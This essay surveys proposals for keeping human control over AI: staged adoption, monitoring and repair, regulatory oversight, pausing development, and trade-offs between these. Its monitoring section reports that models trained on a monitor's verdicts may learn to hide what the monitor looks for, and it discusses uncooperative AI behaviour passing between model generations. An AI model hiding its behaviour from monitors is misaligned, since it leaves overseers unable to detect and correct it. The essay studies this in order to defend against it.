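Chin and colleagues suggest ways for individuals, organisations and humanity to stay able to set goals, sense what is happening, decide and intervene. Most of these address the loss of skills and missing fallbacks, and they work best while people still have those skills.

Chin and colleagues recommend that individuals regularly spend time without AI, review their goals without its help, and keep track of which kinds of thinking they hand over to it. Governments could teach these habits through campaigns like SunSmart, Australia's long-running programme on the dangers of sun exposure. Chin and colleagues admit that their advice requires more self-awareness than the average user has and is hard to apply to children or people in a crisis. AI tools that help people spot misinformation are an imperfect substitute, because they can leave users worse at spotting it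 once the tools are gone.

Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations give an AI system a little more responsibility at a time, and go back one step as soon as it does worse than whatever it replaced. This deliberately applies the Peter principle, a half-serious rule that companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do.

Klarna's return to human customer service is the closest thing to a trial, although the company did not plan it as one. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in the first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. Service got worse mainly in unusual cases, and these figures did not show the decline. A company that adopts AI in stages therefore has to check rare and difficult cases at each step and keep enough people who can take the work back. That is expensive, but it protects against failures that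 a limit on permissions doesn't cover. For example, if the ministry's supplier went bankrupt and the system stopped working, only the caseworkers could help.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish operational decisions from strategic ones. They would let AI help set operational goals, because staff can check the results soon afterwards. For strategy, where mistakes may take years to show, they would let AI provide analysis but have people choose the goals.

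Their proposals for humanity are the least tested. They think humanity should change its goals slowly and through institutions such as the United Nations. They give the ozone layer as an example of humanity controlling something. People detected that the layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer gradually began to recover. Ozone depletion was an easier problem because scientists could measure it and manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals.

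Chin and colleagues also suggest that the few companies that supply most businesses with AI should have duties that increase with their importance, as the largest banks do. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators created five bands for the most important banks, with larger capital buffers in the higher bands. They keep the top band empty to deter any bank from growing into it. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but money in an AI company's reserves would not keep a hospital running during an outage. The equivalent for AI companies might be spare computing capacity, or a duty to help customers switch to a competitor within days.

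Kulveit and colleagues propose strengthening people's political influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The main difficulty is that AI may also influence what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and returning to a chronological feed did not reverse the change. If this holds more widely, democratic reforms and changes to recommendation systems would work better early, because removing an influence later may not undo its effects.

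### Finding and fixing misbehaviour

More spending on monitoring and repairs would reduce the misbehaviour that one generation of AI passes to the next. In EleutherAI's model, tripling monitoring or fixing known misbehaviour six times as fast keeps the uncooperative share of AI labour below 10%. Researchers have tested only parts of this approach. Bakker and Anwar trained models to write more informative reasoning. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. Neither result shows what would happen if a whole company tripled its monitoring.

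The best time to invest is before AI does most of the research, because AI systems will increasingly do the checking too. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee others. A chain of such systems is also more likely to fail than any single step in it. If people oversee one AI system, which oversees a stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and each of these three steps independently works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

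Researchers are looking for ways to make oversight by AI more dependable. They could have AI systems debate each other, or combine people with weaker but more trusted systems. Casper and colleagues also describe an AI that pursues no goals and only estimates how likely a proposed action is to break a safety rule, so that it can block dangerous ones. To show how urgent this work is, they want companies to measure the share of AI research that AI now does, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capabilities work.

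Better oversight could also speed up the development it is supposed to make safe. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could also use methods for overseeing very capable systems to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can also make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Developers can partly avoid this by keeping some monitors out of training.

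Funding new methods may be less urgent than getting developers to use existing ones. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them.

### Watching small and large risks together

Kasirzadeh wants to close the gaps between regulators. One group of experts studies bias and privacy, another studies catastrophes, and harms that combine across those fields can go unnoticed. The ministry's disaster required both a shortage of caseworkers and a change in the tax office's records, and either might have looked harmless to a regulator who saw only that one.

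She proposes two tiers of oversight. Many bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency powers similar to those for nuclear weapons. The sector bodies could start now, but the central authority would have to exist before developers build systems capable of causing a sudden catastrophe.

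Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can track so many small effects. She replies that recognising how complicated the connections are lets regulators choose more carefully what to monitor. Her reply explains why tracking would be useful, but doesn't show that it is possible. Regulators could begin with something simpler, such as a shared list of which hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the same AI supplier.

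### Slowing or pausing development

A slowdown would give people more time for every other measure, but its value depends on how they use that time. In the earlier example of Russell's transition, people had six years left and six years' worth of work to do, but competition let them do only half a year's worth each year. If AI development stopped and the work continued at that pace, the pause would have to last six years for them to finish in time. If the pause also freed researchers from competition and doubled their pace, three years would be enough.

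Similarly, in EleutherAI's model, a slowdown lowers the uncooperative share only if developers also do more monitoring and fixing for each step of AI progress. The evidence for a pause is therefore limited to modelling. The proposed American ban on superintelligence could provide a real test, but it is still a bill.

A pause in development would also do little to prevent passive loss of control. The ministry could keep replacing caseworkers with the AI system it already had, and its remaining staff would keep losing practice. To prevent that, the government would have to slow the adoption of AI as well as its development.

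The main objection to a pause is that a company or country that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. An international agreement would help only if each side could check that the others were complying. Casper and colleagues describe security features in chips that could prove who is running what, where and on what scale, without revealing trade secrets. Engineers still have to make these features efficient and build them into data centres. Their report leaves out policy and takes no position on whether countries should pause. Even a verified pause could lose some of its benefit if companies kept buying chips during it and then resumed development at a much faster rate.

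### The proposals compared

Reversibility in this table means how easily people could undo a measure that turned out to be a mistake.

| Proposal | Factor it would change | Earliest useful stage | Main uncertainty | Reversibility | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring people's influence | Late detection | Now, to record a baseline | Whether figures can separate help from displacement | Easy | Argued for |
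| Legal limits on AI's role, and taxes on its revenue | Delegation | Before institutions depend on AI | Whether enough countries take part | Moderate | Mostly argued for |
| Restricting tasks, access and permissions | How much damage a failure can do | Before each deployment | Whether the limits survive commercial pressure | Easy | Tried in single organisations |
| Staged adoption with trained staff in reserve | Lost skill, missing fallbacks | While staff can still do the work | Whether rare failures appear in time | Easy while the staff remain | Klarna's unplanned reversal |
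| Extra duties for the largest AI suppliers | Shared points of failure | Now | What a supplier should hold in reserve | Moderate | Tried on banks |
| Stronger democratic processes and AI delegates | Lost political influence | While governments still need citizens | Whether AI shapes what citizens want | Moderate | Argued for |
| More monitoring and fixing | Misbehaviour that passes between models | Before AI does most AI research | Whether AI overseers are trustworthy | Easy | Parts tested, overall effect modelled |
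| Sector monitoring with central oversight | Gaps between regulators | Now for sectors, before very capable AI for the centre | Whether anyone can trace combined effects | Easy for sectors, hard for the centre | Argued for |
| Slowing or pausing development | Too little time for correction | Before the work needed exceeds the time left | Whether competitors also stop | Easy to end | Modelled |

The drawback of a measure that is easy to undo is that the people it inconveniences can undo it. In an afternoon, the ministry could raise its limit of 500 stopped payments, perhaps because a minister was tired of delays. An expensive emergency staff would probably disappear in the first budget cut after a few quiet years.

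### Where the proposals conflict

An authority that can halt AI development must be able to see who is running large computations and to stop them. It could misuse those powers to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party while exempting the government's own systems. In the invented country, where the government no longer depended as much on its workers, citizens would have had little power to object.

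Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting the authority stop AI systems but not use them, by extending its power to the government's own systems, and by making every order expire unless a court renews it. These protections rely on courts and elections, so a country would be wise to set up the authority while both still work well. Even then, people would accept some risk of political abuse in return for a lower risk of losing control to AI, and nobody can measure either risk well.

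Reducing concentration in the AI industry can make a slowdown harder. Chin and colleagues suggest supporting new AI companies so that society depends less on a few large ones. But each new company is another competitor that would have to agree to a pause. According to Casper and colleagues, models that anyone can download also spread power and reduce single points of failure, but users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. Releasing one is therefore much harder to reverse than any intervention in the table.

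Taxing AI could increase the state's dependence on AI companies. In year 15, the invented country got 96 billion of its 160 billion crowns in revenue from taxing AI profits. If it raised that tax by half and the companies stayed, it would get 144 billion out of 208 billion, raising the share from 60% to 69%. Citizens might receive more money, but from a government with even more reason to please the companies. Giving citizens shares in the companies would avoid some of this dependence.

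Protecting people's opinions can also threaten their freedom. Chin and colleagues suggest slowing down a person's interactions when AI recommendations are significantly changing their ideology, but a platform or government would have to monitor that person's beliefs to do this. They also suggest ranking posts for everyone by how well they bridge divisions, which would be less intrusive.

The proposals even disagree about speed. Kulveit and colleagues want faster democratic processes, while Chin and colleagues think slowness may be an advantage when humanity sets its goals. These views are compatible if stopping AI is quick and handing over more control is slow. The ministry could let any senior caseworker suspend its system immediately, but require a parliamentary vote before cutting more caseworkers.
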